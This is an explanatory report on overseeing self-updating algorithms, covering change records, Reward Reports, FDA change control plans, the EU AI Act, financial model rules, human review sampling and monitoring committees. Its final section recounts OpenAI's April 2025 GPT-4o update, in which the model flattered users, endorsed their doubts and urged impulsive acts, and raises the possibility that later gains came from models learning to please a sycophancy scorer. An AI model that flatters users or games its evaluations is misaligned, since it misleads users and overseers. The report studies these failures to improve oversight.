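When an alarm goes off at the benefits office, staff need to know what changed, when it changed and which claims each version handled. The program makes about 65 updates a quarter, too many for staff to remember. A late appeal may concern a decision made dozens of versions earlier. The office can identify the rule that produced that decision only if it stores a version number with every score.

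### What a change record holds

A good change record lets someone who did not work on an update judge and reverse it. The sample entry below covers four weeks of learning that the office combined into one update and tested on a small share of claims.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 41, replacing 40. The reference version is 38 |
| Dates | Learning stopped on 28 August 2026. Trial from 31 August to 25 September. Full release on 28 September |
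| Data used | 1,900 checks from 3 to 28 August, 100 of them random, with 363 errors. Another 100 random checks kept for monitoring |
| Signal weights | Overpayments and underpayments count equally. A random check counts up to 10 times as much as other checks. Appeals stay out of training |
| Size of change | Largest change: "recent change of address", from 0.50 to 0.54. This is up 8% on version 40 and 20% on version 38 (limit 25%). Of 500 selected claims, 431 match version 38's choices (minimum 400) |
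| Groups affected | Checks on seasonal workers rise from 30 to 38 a week. Too few cases to compare this group's error rates |
| Test results | All 60 regression cases correct. The trial found 19 errors in 100 checks (14 or fewer would have meant a rollback) |
| Approved by | Head of claims, 25 September, on condition that staff examine seasonal workers' results by 23 October |
| How to reverse | Restore the stored copy of version 40, which took 12 minutes in the last rehearsal. Keep outcomes from version 41's claims out of training until staff have examined them |

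The entry gives the size of the change twice because an office that recorded only the 8% would not notice that the weight had used up most of its 25% allowance. It also records that the tests could not settle the effect on seasonal workers, so the next reader knows where to look first. The data field should point to a list of the exact claims, so that the office can retrain without one team's results if they turn out to be wrong.

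The office should record rejected updates too, so readers can see how many candidates the developer tried on the same test cases before one passed.

If the office released an update every night, nobody would have time to approve each one. The software could fill in most of the fields, and a manager could approve the limits in advance. Each entry should then state that the software released the update automatically and name the person who approved the limits. Listing the manager as the approver of 65 updates they never saw would be misleading.

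### Reward Reports

Developers often describe a model in a "model card", a short document that gives its intended use, test results and known weaknesses, usually as they were at release. Because the benefits office's algorithm adjusts itself, its card could be out of date by the next morning.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative called a Reward Report, a document that a team keeps current for as long as the system is in use. It describes what the system optimizes and why the designers chose that goal, who has a say in the system, how the system works and how the team evaluates it. It also includes a log of past changes and a maintenance plan, which sets how often the team will revise the report and what would trigger an earlier revision.

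The change record shows that a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.54. In the Reward Report, the office would explain that it learns from confirmed errors because it wants every claimant to receive the right amount, and that it expects these errors to reveal underpayments as well as overpayments. If staff then find fewer and fewer underpayments, they can check this written assumption against the results. Cursor might have written a similar note saying that its coding model would ask questions only when a request was ambiguous, and the falling rate of edits would have contradicted that expectation.

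Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with systems such as Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Their examples show that people can write such reports, but not that the reports prevent harm, which probably depends on whether anyone with authority reads them.

### The FDA's change control plan

A company that sells a medical device in the United States generally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is impractical for software that changes every month. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to authorize planned changes in advance, through a document called a predetermined change control plan. The plan is optional, and the FDA reviews it together with the device.

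The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The August 2025 reissue (FDA, 2025) keeps the same title and the plan's three parts. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the reissue also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new submission. The table shows the three parts, with examples of what the benefits office might write if it needed such a plan.

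| Part | What it contains | Possible wording at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, its expected effect, how often it will happen, and whether software or a person puts it into use | "Refit the existing weights every four weeks. Add no new inputs." |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing, with pass marks fixed in advance | "Release only if a trial of 100 checks finds at least 15 errors." |
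| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect | "A higher weight on changes of address may burden people who move for work." |

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes, each of which the company can test. The 2024 edition of the guidance says that tests should compare a new version with both the original device and the most recent version. This is sensible because each comparison, when used alone, failed in one of Feng and colleagues' simulations. The FDA lets the company choose the statistical test. It also asks the company to explain how it will prevent developers from learning too much about test cases that they use repeatedly.

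If an update misses its pass mark, the company should record the failure and not release the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a program sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the program to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The retrained program passes the test, and the company releases it without asking the FDA again. In a second scenario, the retrained program can also predict instability before it begins. The company can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

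#### Automatic changes

The guidance covers changes that software implements by itself, which it calls "continuous learning". At an agency webinar, recorded in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a staff member confirmed that the guidance applies to adaptive devices. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes but that they add complexity. It suggests that companies set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates and recommends discussing such plans with the agency before applying.

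The guidance doesn't say what those guardrails should be. Limits on each update and on the total distance from the reference version would be natural candidates. In all six of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the company tests each change before releasing it, so none shows an acceptable plan for automatic changes. A company that wants a device to update itself every night would have little to follow when negotiating its plan.

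A plan must also say whether a change will apply to every device or only to some. In one example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition and releases the new version only at certain sites. Two hospitals may then use different versions of the same product, so the labelling has to describe the version each hospital has.

#### Labelling and monitoring

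The labelling should tell users that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorized plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the company should describe what it changed, the data and evidence behind the change, and how the device now performs. It should leave out planned changes that are not yet in the user's version, because users might rely on abilities the device doesn't have.

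The FDA expects companies to monitor safety and effectiveness as changes go into use. It asks them to consider how they will:

- trace harmful events to a particular update
- detect worse results among groups of patients
- decide when to return to an earlier version
- tell patients if the updated model gives a meaningfully different result on their old data.

The last question also matters outside medicine. If version 40 selected a claim that version 41 would not have selected, the benefits office needs a policy on whether to tell the claimant.

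#### What still needs a new submission

An authorized plan covers a change only if the plan lists it and the company follows the agreed method. The company will usually need a new submission in these cases:

- **The plan doesn't include a significant change.** For example, a plan might allow a skin-lesion program to work with more smartphone cameras. The company could not use it to add a heat-sensing camera.
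- **The company uses a different method.** In another version of the ventilator example, the company had to judge the correct settings by a different standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission even though the plan lists the change itself.
- **The device gets a new use.** A version of the skin-lesion program for patients instead of doctors would bring risks that the plan did not consider.
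- **The company changes the plan.** The FDA will generally review a revised plan together with the device.

FDA guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. A company that departs from the plan is generally selling a device that the law treats as adulterated and misbranded, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

The law also limits which version of a device companies can use for comparison. Many companies win clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. They can use the modified version only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Like the benefits office's reference version, this rule keeps changes that no outsider has examined out of the baseline.

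However, the FDA does not intend to reassess whether the changes made under the plan were adequate when a company next applies. If the agreed tests missed a fault, the company's own monitoring is the main chance of catching it.

### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

A change control plan works best when someone can list the changes in advance. This is harder with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and often depends on a large general-purpose model from another company. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to seek opinions. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

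*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out a gap in present quality rules. They require a company to verify a device again after changing its design, but a generative device may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any distinct change. The paper suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for falling performance.

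The most important question is whether this monitoring could replace some of the evidence companies now supply before release. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. The company would repeat its premarket tests on a modified device, using the original results as a baseline. A change control plan could describe how to carry out these repeat tests.

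The paper also includes the question of what should happen when a supplier changes the underlying model, since the device's manufacturer may not know about the change. One idea is that suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file, with a commitment to notify companies of updates. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. In 2024, Innolitics suggested that a manufacturer could rerun a fixed set of tests every night to detect unannounced changes.

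The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports controls after release that match a device's risk and intended use. The Chamber opposes sharp boundaries between risk categories because companies might design products to fall just inside the lower-risk one. It also wants the FDA to give examples of when a shadow run provides reliable enough evidence.

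Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to companies that make these devices, strongly favours relying more on monitoring. It argues that a study before release describes only one version, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz is more doubtful that much will change. The FDA has said before that evidence gathered after release could fill gaps, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept such evidence. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

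Innolitics is right that a study of one version provides little evidence about a version released two years later. But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have encountered it, and it can be very slow to find faults that affect small groups. Requiring less evidence before release makes most sense where mistakes quickly become visible and staff can reverse them, and much less sense for a device that could cause rare but fatal errors.

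### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has specific rules for "high-risk" systems that continue to learn. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The benefits office's program only selects claims for checking, but those checks can lead to such decisions, so an office in the EU would be wise to assume that the program is high-risk.

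Article 15(4) requires developers to design systems that keep learning in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Developers must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain. The Article names no measures and sets no numerical standard. Random checks and reweighting would be reasonable ways for the office to comply. A small step size alone would not be enough, because it only slows a loop down.

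Article 43(4) resembles the FDA's plan. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and needs a new one after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider (the organization that develops the system or has it developed) determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

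The FDA reviews a medical company's plan for changes before authorizing it, whereas the Act lets the provider of a benefits system carry out the conformity assessment itself. An office that built its own program could therefore write a very broad list of planned changes without needing an outsider to approve it before release, though a regulator could still object later.

Several other duties would apply to the office:

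- **Logging.** Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, including those that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Documentation.** The technical documentation must describe relevant changes made during the system's life, and the provider must keep it for ten years after release.
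- **Oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Monitoring.** Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan.

Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. If someone appeals after five months and the case takes another 60 days, the office could delete the record of how the program scored the claim before the case is decided. The office should keep those logs until the time for appeals has passed.

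These duties were due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Articles 12, 14, 15, 43 and 72 do not yet bind the benefits office. Other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain practices (since February 2025) and its duties for developers of general-purpose models (since August 2025).

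### Trading algorithms and bank models

Financial regulators had to deal with fast automated decisions earlier. In the EU, Article 9 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires investment firms that use algorithms to trade to assess and validate their trading systems, algorithms and strategies every year, along with their governance and emergency arrangements. Risk-management staff write a validation report, internal auditors examine it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any faults it found.

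The yearly exercise includes a stress test, in which the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The benefits office could similarly test how its program behaves in a week with twice the usual number of claims.

Between annual assessments, the Regulation also requires someone chosen by senior management to review each material change before it goes into use, in more depth if the change is larger. The firm must record when it changed its software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. It must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once in an emergency.

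These rules assume that a person makes each change. The Regulation does not say whether an algorithm's nightly adjustment of its weights is a material change. If a firm decides that it isn't, the algorithm could change considerably between annual assessments without anyone reviewing it. The firm could solve this by setting a limit on the algorithm's total distance from the last approved version and treating any change beyond that limit as material.

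US bank regulators no longer recommend a fixed interval for reviewing banks' models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, which became the main guidance on model risk and called for banks to review each model at least once a year. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with guidance that lets a bank decide how often to review a model according to the risk. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a credit model that retrains itself, but not a generative AI chatbot that learns from customers.

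### Who sets the review interval

| Rule or proposal | Fixed interval for reviewing the system | What the operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | None | How often to update and monitor, subject to the FDA's review of the plan |
| EU AI Act | None | The timetable in its monitoring plan |
| Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 | Once a year | Whether to review more often, and which changes are material |
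| US bank guidance of 2026 | None | How often to review each model, according to its risk |
| Reward Reports | None, and voluntary | How often to revise the report, and what triggers an earlier revision |

Only the EU's trading rules set a fixed interval. A fixed date is easy for a regulator to enforce, and a busy manager can't keep putting the review off. But some systems change far more often than others in a year. A model retrained every quarter changes four times between annual reviews, while the benefits office's program changes about 260 times.

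An operator who may choose the interval between reviews can match it to the pace of change, but can also choose one that is far too long. The office could reduce this risk by requiring a review whenever a set time has passed since the last one or the algorithm has changed by a set amount from the reference version.

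## Carrying out a periodic human review

Even with update limits, release tests and alarms in place, the benefits office has reason to pay people to review the program on a schedule. Update limits, for example, control how fast and how far a rule moves, but not in which direction.

Tests and alarms catch only the problems that someone thought to check for. The people who design a program usually also choose the test cases and pass marks, so if they forgot about underpayments when they chose the outcome signal, they probably left them out of the tests too. Suppose a staff shortage means that each check now delays a payment by three weeks, and some claimants can't pay their rent. No alarm goes off, because the program still finds as many errors as before.

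A reviewer who hears about the delays can ask whether finding the most errors is still the right goal. Each week, 400 of the 500 checks are made on people whose claims are correct. The program can't learn from its outcomes how much hardship the office should accept in return for finding 100 errors.

Human reviewers can have the same blind spots as the program, especially if they helped to build it or look only at its usual charts. A review is most useful when it brings in information from outside the system, such as case files, complaints or a change in the law. An April 2025 memo from OMB, the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to conduct "periodic human review" of high-impact AI where feasible. It leaves the method and timetable to each agency.

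### The review procedure

Reviewers should first freeze a copy of the live version so that it doesn't change while they work. They then score the same week of claims with this copy and with the reference version. If each version selects 500 claims to check and 431 are the same, each also selects 69 that the other doesn't. Staff should check both sets of 69, including the claims that the live version dropped.

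In its *Model risk management principles for banks*, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority similarly expects banks that use self-changing models to test for material changes that build up over time. They should compare the model's outputs before and after the change with actual outcomes.

Changes that people approve can add up too. If reviewers approve a 25% rise in the same weight every quarter, the weight will be 2.4 times its original size after a year. The office should therefore also keep the original release and include it in the comparison.

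The change record should help explain the differences. Reviewers should look for weights that keep reaching their limits, changes to the outcome signal, and candidates that failed several times before passing. They should also check whether people did what they promised. In the earlier sample entry, the head of claims approved version 41 on condition that staff examine seasonal workers' results by 23 October, so a reviewer in December should ask to see those results.

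Next, reviewers judge individual claims from the files. They write down the relevant facts and whether they would check the claim before they see the program's score or what it did. Some claims should be chosen at random, so that reviewers can estimate how often the program goes wrong. Others should be borderline, such as those ranked between 450th and 550th, where a small change in a weight can decide whether someone faces a check. Reviewers should keep the two sets separate, because borderline claims would distort the estimate.

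Subgroup results are harder to interpret. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits that compared an updated model with its frozen original on the same new cases, to find out whether updating had changed the gap between two groups in the share of actual positive cases that the model found. In one set of 2,000 audits, each used 1,250 cases in each of ten periods, and a change had to exceed 0.5 percentage points to count. With one standard method of calculating the margin of error, 78 audits reached the right conclusion, three reached a wrong one and 1,919 were inconclusive. Another standard method, applied to the same data, gave 376 right conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 that the gap had narrowed when it had not. Reviewers should therefore choose the method before they see the results, and accept that audits will often be inconclusive.

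A smaller gap between groups isn't always an improvement. Suppose the old version finds 30% of the errors in employees' claims and 20% of those in self-employed people's claims, and the new version finds 20% in both. The gap has disappeared only because the program got worse at finding errors in employees' claims. Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting each group's results as well as the gap.

Complaints can reveal problems in groups too small for statistical analysis. A single well-documented complaint may be enough to show that the program misreads a form. But people who don't know that the office owes them money won't complain, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the program is working correctly.

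Finally, the reviewers make a decision.

| Decision | When it fits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Reviewers can explain the differences and find no serious fault | The live version becomes the new reference version |
| Restrict | The fault affects one type of claim or one use | Staff handle those claims, and the program handles the rest |
| Roll back | Updates caused the fault, and an earlier version does better | The office restores the earlier version |
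| Retire | The goal is wrong, or a simpler method works as well | The office keeps a copy for appeals and comparisons |

If reviewers haven't decided by the due date, the program should stop learning until they do. Otherwise a manager could get an update approved by delaying the review.

### How many cases to examine

Reviewers first have to define a fault. At the benefits office, they could define it as a score that the office couldn't defend if it saw how the program had reached it, for example because the program treated monthly income as weekly. This is more useful than counting every missed error. A missed error isn't necessarily a fault, because the program can select only 500 claims and even a good version misses some errors. A random sample of 299 claims would contain about nine missed errors.

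Suppose a share p of all decisions are faulty. The chance that one random decision is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n random decisions are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the fault rate is below p, a clean sample must have at most a 5% chance of occurring when the rate is p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives:

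n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so reviewers need 299 cases. They need 149 cases for a rate of 2% and 59 for 5%. Medical researchers use the same formula. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin* assumed that 6% of patients would have a reaction to the drugs and calculated a sample size of 48.4 patients.

If none of n patients has a complication, the risk is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces this shortcut, the "rule of three", to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" The rule works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, when the risk p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

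A fault rate just below 1% would still mean almost 1,300 faulty decisions among the quarter's 130,000 claims. But 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate is probably lower. If every fault rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 299 clean cases would be 1/301, or about 0.33%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper limit in later calculations as a precaution can backfire, and recommend using all the available information.

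That advice is harder to follow for an adaptive system. If a locked system passed four quarterly reviews, reviewers could combine the samples into 1,196 clean cases and lower the limit to 0.25%. The benefits office can't simply do this, because the earlier samples come from versions it no longer uses.

Even within one quarter, most decisions come from older versions of the algorithm. In a random sample of 299 decisions from the quarter, only about 23 would come from the last week. If a new fault affected 5% of that week's decisions, the reviewers would have a 31% chance of seeing none of the affected ones. They should instead use the frozen copy to score a random sample of recent claims.

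#### When reviewers find faults

Finding one fault doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%, but 299 cases are no longer enough to show that it is below.

| Faults found | Upper limit on the fault rate from 299 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

Reviewers should choose a row before they start. If they examine 299 cases, find one fault and then extend the sample to 473, they give the program a second chance to pass. A program with a fault rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

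Planning for a larger sample also makes a good program more likely to pass. If the true fault rate is 0.1%, the program has a 74% chance of getting through 299 cases without a fault and a 92% chance of having no more than one fault in 473.

The office should correct a serious fault even if the program's estimated error rate is acceptable. If one case shows that the program misreads a form, the office should correct every claim that used that form.

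#### When reviewers make mistakes

The formula assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the sample. If they notice only a share s of them, the chance of finding a fault in a random case falls from p to s × p:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × p)

Reviewers who catch 80% of errors need to check 373 cases and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and those who catch 50% need 598 cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

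The office can estimate s, the share of faulty claims that reviewers catch, by hiding some claims with known faults among the others. If it hides 20 and the reviewers find 16, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The hidden faults need to resemble real ones, or the reviewers will seem better than they are.

Reviewers can also see faults that aren't there. If they wrongly reject 1% of sound decisions, they have a 95% chance of reporting at least one fault in 299 sound decisions. A second person should therefore examine every suspected fault before it is counted.

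### How often to review

The time between reviews should depend on how quickly the system can change. If a weight may grow by 2% a night, the number of updates it takes to reach a 25% total limit is:

ln(1.25) / ln(1.02) = 11.3

At five updates a week, the weight reaches the limit on the 12th update, after a little over two weeks. A quarterly review is therefore safe only if the weight stops changing once it reaches the limit.

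A weight that has stopped can't respond to new evidence, though. To make the 25% allowance last all 65 updates, the office would have to cut the nightly limit to 0.34%, and the program would then adapt very slowly. The office could instead hold a review when a weight has nearly used up its allowance.

| What starts a review | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A date | It happens even when every measure looks normal | A fast change can do harm for weeks first |
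| An alarm or accumulated change | It happens soon after a detected problem | It may never happen if nobody measures the problem |
| Whichever comes first | Each covers some of the other's failures | Frequent triggers can overwhelm the reviewers |

If a fault begins at a random point in the quarter and no alarm detects it, it lasts six and a half weeks on average before the next quarterly review. Reviewing monthly would cut this to about two weeks but require three times as many reviews.

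In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) argues that a system should be audited again when it changes, rather than at fixed intervals. In September 2025, Facchini asked four language models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in their names and universities. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so an employer there could rely on results that no longer describe the model in use.

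This is good evidence that an audit can go out of date within a year, and it shows why triggers aren't enough. Nothing in the fourth model's responses revealed that it had changed, so an employer relying on triggers would have had no reason to order an audit. Facchini wants providers to announce changes and attach a version record to every response. Until they do, anyone who uses a provider's model also needs to repeat the tests on a schedule.

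A trigger based on accumulated change also fails when benefit rules change and the program doesn't respond, because the program's distance from the reference version stays at zero while its decisions get worse.

The strongest arrangement combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. OMB requires agencies to schedule periodic reassessments of high-impact AI and to set requirements for reassessment after a significant modification. The memo defines a significant modification as a change that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise lists the frequency and extent of a model's changes among the reasons to check it more or less often.

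Triggers have to leave enough time for a review. If the weight grows 2% a night, a trigger set at 20% growth goes off on the tenth night, only two nights before the weight reaches its limit. A trigger set at 10% goes off on the fifth night, which leaves a week. But if the weight keeps growing and reviewers approve each change, the 10% trigger will go off every week.

The office could deal with this by making triggered reviews short. Reviewers would examine only the weight that had moved and the claims it affected, and leave the full procedure for the quarterly review. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) suggests another way to save work, in which the auditor identifies the possible later versions that would preserve the property under audit, such as equal error rates for two groups. The operator could then reserve new fairness audits for updates outside that set.

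### Systems that change every few hours

A system that updates every five hours, as Cursor's coding model can, produces about 33 versions a week. If one person needed eight hours to review a version properly, Cursor would need about seven full-time reviewers to examine them all. It would also replace each version before the review was finished.

People should therefore review the process that produces the versions. They can examine how the company defines the reward, which tests each candidate has to pass, how much the model may change between reviews, and who can change these rules. They can also submit a deliberately faulty candidate to see whether the tests stop it. They should do this on a separate copy of the release system, in case the tests miss it.

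Reviewers also need evidence that the company follows its own process. They could pick 59 release records at random from the more than 400 versions produced in a quarter. If every record shows that the tests ran and the candidate passed, the reviewers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of releases broke the rules. About 20 versions could still have broken them, so the reviewers should also examine the largest changes, the versions that only narrowly passed and every version that the company rolled back.

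Some faults develop too gradually to show up in any single version, such as the fall in the share of Cursor's responses that contained edits. Reviewers should therefore plot the main measures over the whole quarter. They should also examine a random sample of one frozen version's work in detail. Their findings about that version will remain useful for longer if a limit on total change keeps later versions close to it.

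### Data monitoring committees

Clinical trials provide a useful model for who should carry out a review. A data monitoring committee of experts examines a trial's results while it is running and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. Outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees in 1967 because they doubted that people closely involved in a trial could judge its early results objectively.

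According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), committee members should have no other role in the trial and no continuing financial relationship with its sponsor apart from their fee. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. However, very strict rules could exclude the experts who know most about the subject. Many committees therefore hold an open session with the sponsor and then discuss the results in private. The benefits office could likewise have the developers explain their updates and then leave before the reviewers discuss the results.

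While the trial is running, usually only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports can compare results between the treatment groups. The office's reviewers should likewise get the full change record, complaints and case files directly, instead of a summary written by the developers. In many trials, a separate group of experts decides whether each patient's outcome meets the trial's definition, without knowing which treatment the patient received. This is a good precedent for judging claims without seeing the scores.

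Before the committee analyses any results, it agrees a written charter that sets out its meeting schedule, the data it will receive and the recommendations it can make. The FDA notes that committees usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. It also warns that repeated checks can produce false alarms. If each quarterly review had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the office would have a 19% chance of at least one a year.

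Thresholds set in advance make it harder to explain away bad results. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, includes a table of such thresholds. The investigators would consider stopping the trial after two serious adverse events among the first 13 to 27 patients, or three among the first 28 to 44. At those points, the probability that the true rate of such events was above the acceptable maximum of 4% would be at least 90%.

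These committees only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. The office's reviewers need more power, because a manager who depends on the program to find 100 errors a week may be reluctant to switch it off. The reviewers should be able to pause learning or order a rollback themselves. In banking, the Federal Reserve likewise says that "effective challenge" requires expertise, independence and enough influence to bring about change, and the PRA expects the people who validate models to have access to the board.

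The comparison also fails because a trial usually tests a fixed treatment against a control group and then ends. The office's program changes every night, has no planned end, and has no control group unless the office creates one. The FDA suggests that monitoring committees may be best suited to relatively simple adaptive trials, and that a separate committee could handle more complex changes. It also considers these committees impractical for many short trials, so they would be even less practical for approving updates every five hours.

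Finally, a monitoring committee shouldn't redesign a trial after seeing the results, because it could choose a new goal that the treatment already seems to meet. Reviewers of an adaptive system have to be free to question its goal, but they could create the same problem by rewriting the goal themselves. The office can avoid this by letting reviewers recommend a new goal, asking other people to define it, and testing the revised program on claims neither group has seen.

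## How well human review works

A review can fail because the reviewers miss a fault, or because they notice it and nobody acts. Both happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

### The GPT-4o update

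OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The company tests many small changes to a model's training separately, combines them into one update and tests the result before launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

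Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Two changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives approval a quarter of the total weight, the honest reply wins by 0.85 to 0.675. If a second change raises approval's weight to half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem.

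OpenAI tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

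Expert testers also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these vague doubts and the good test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the fault clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

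#### Judgement and authority

The testers noticed a problem that every formal test had missed, but they could not name it, so nobody knew what to measure next. It's also hard to tell how reliable their unease was as a warning. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, and if testers had felt uneasy about all of them, their unease about this one would have been little help. A company can find out how reliable such doubts are by recording them before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

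The evidence on the testers' authority is clearer. They could raise doubts, but these did not stop the release. OpenAI did not yet treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a release, so better judgement alone might not have changed the outcome.

OpenAI could have let the testers delay the launch while someone worked out what felt wrong and tested for it, without giving them a permanent veto. The company expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, so a week's delay would probably have affected users little.

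#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

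OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported progress three months later. On a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score means less sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early tests with real traffic, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users than the latest GPT-4o.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained the new models. If the same kind of scorer produced the test results, some of the improvement could come from the models learning to produce replies that score well. Human judges who had no part in the training could check this by rating a sample of replies.

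OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The update that followed reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The addendum also introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

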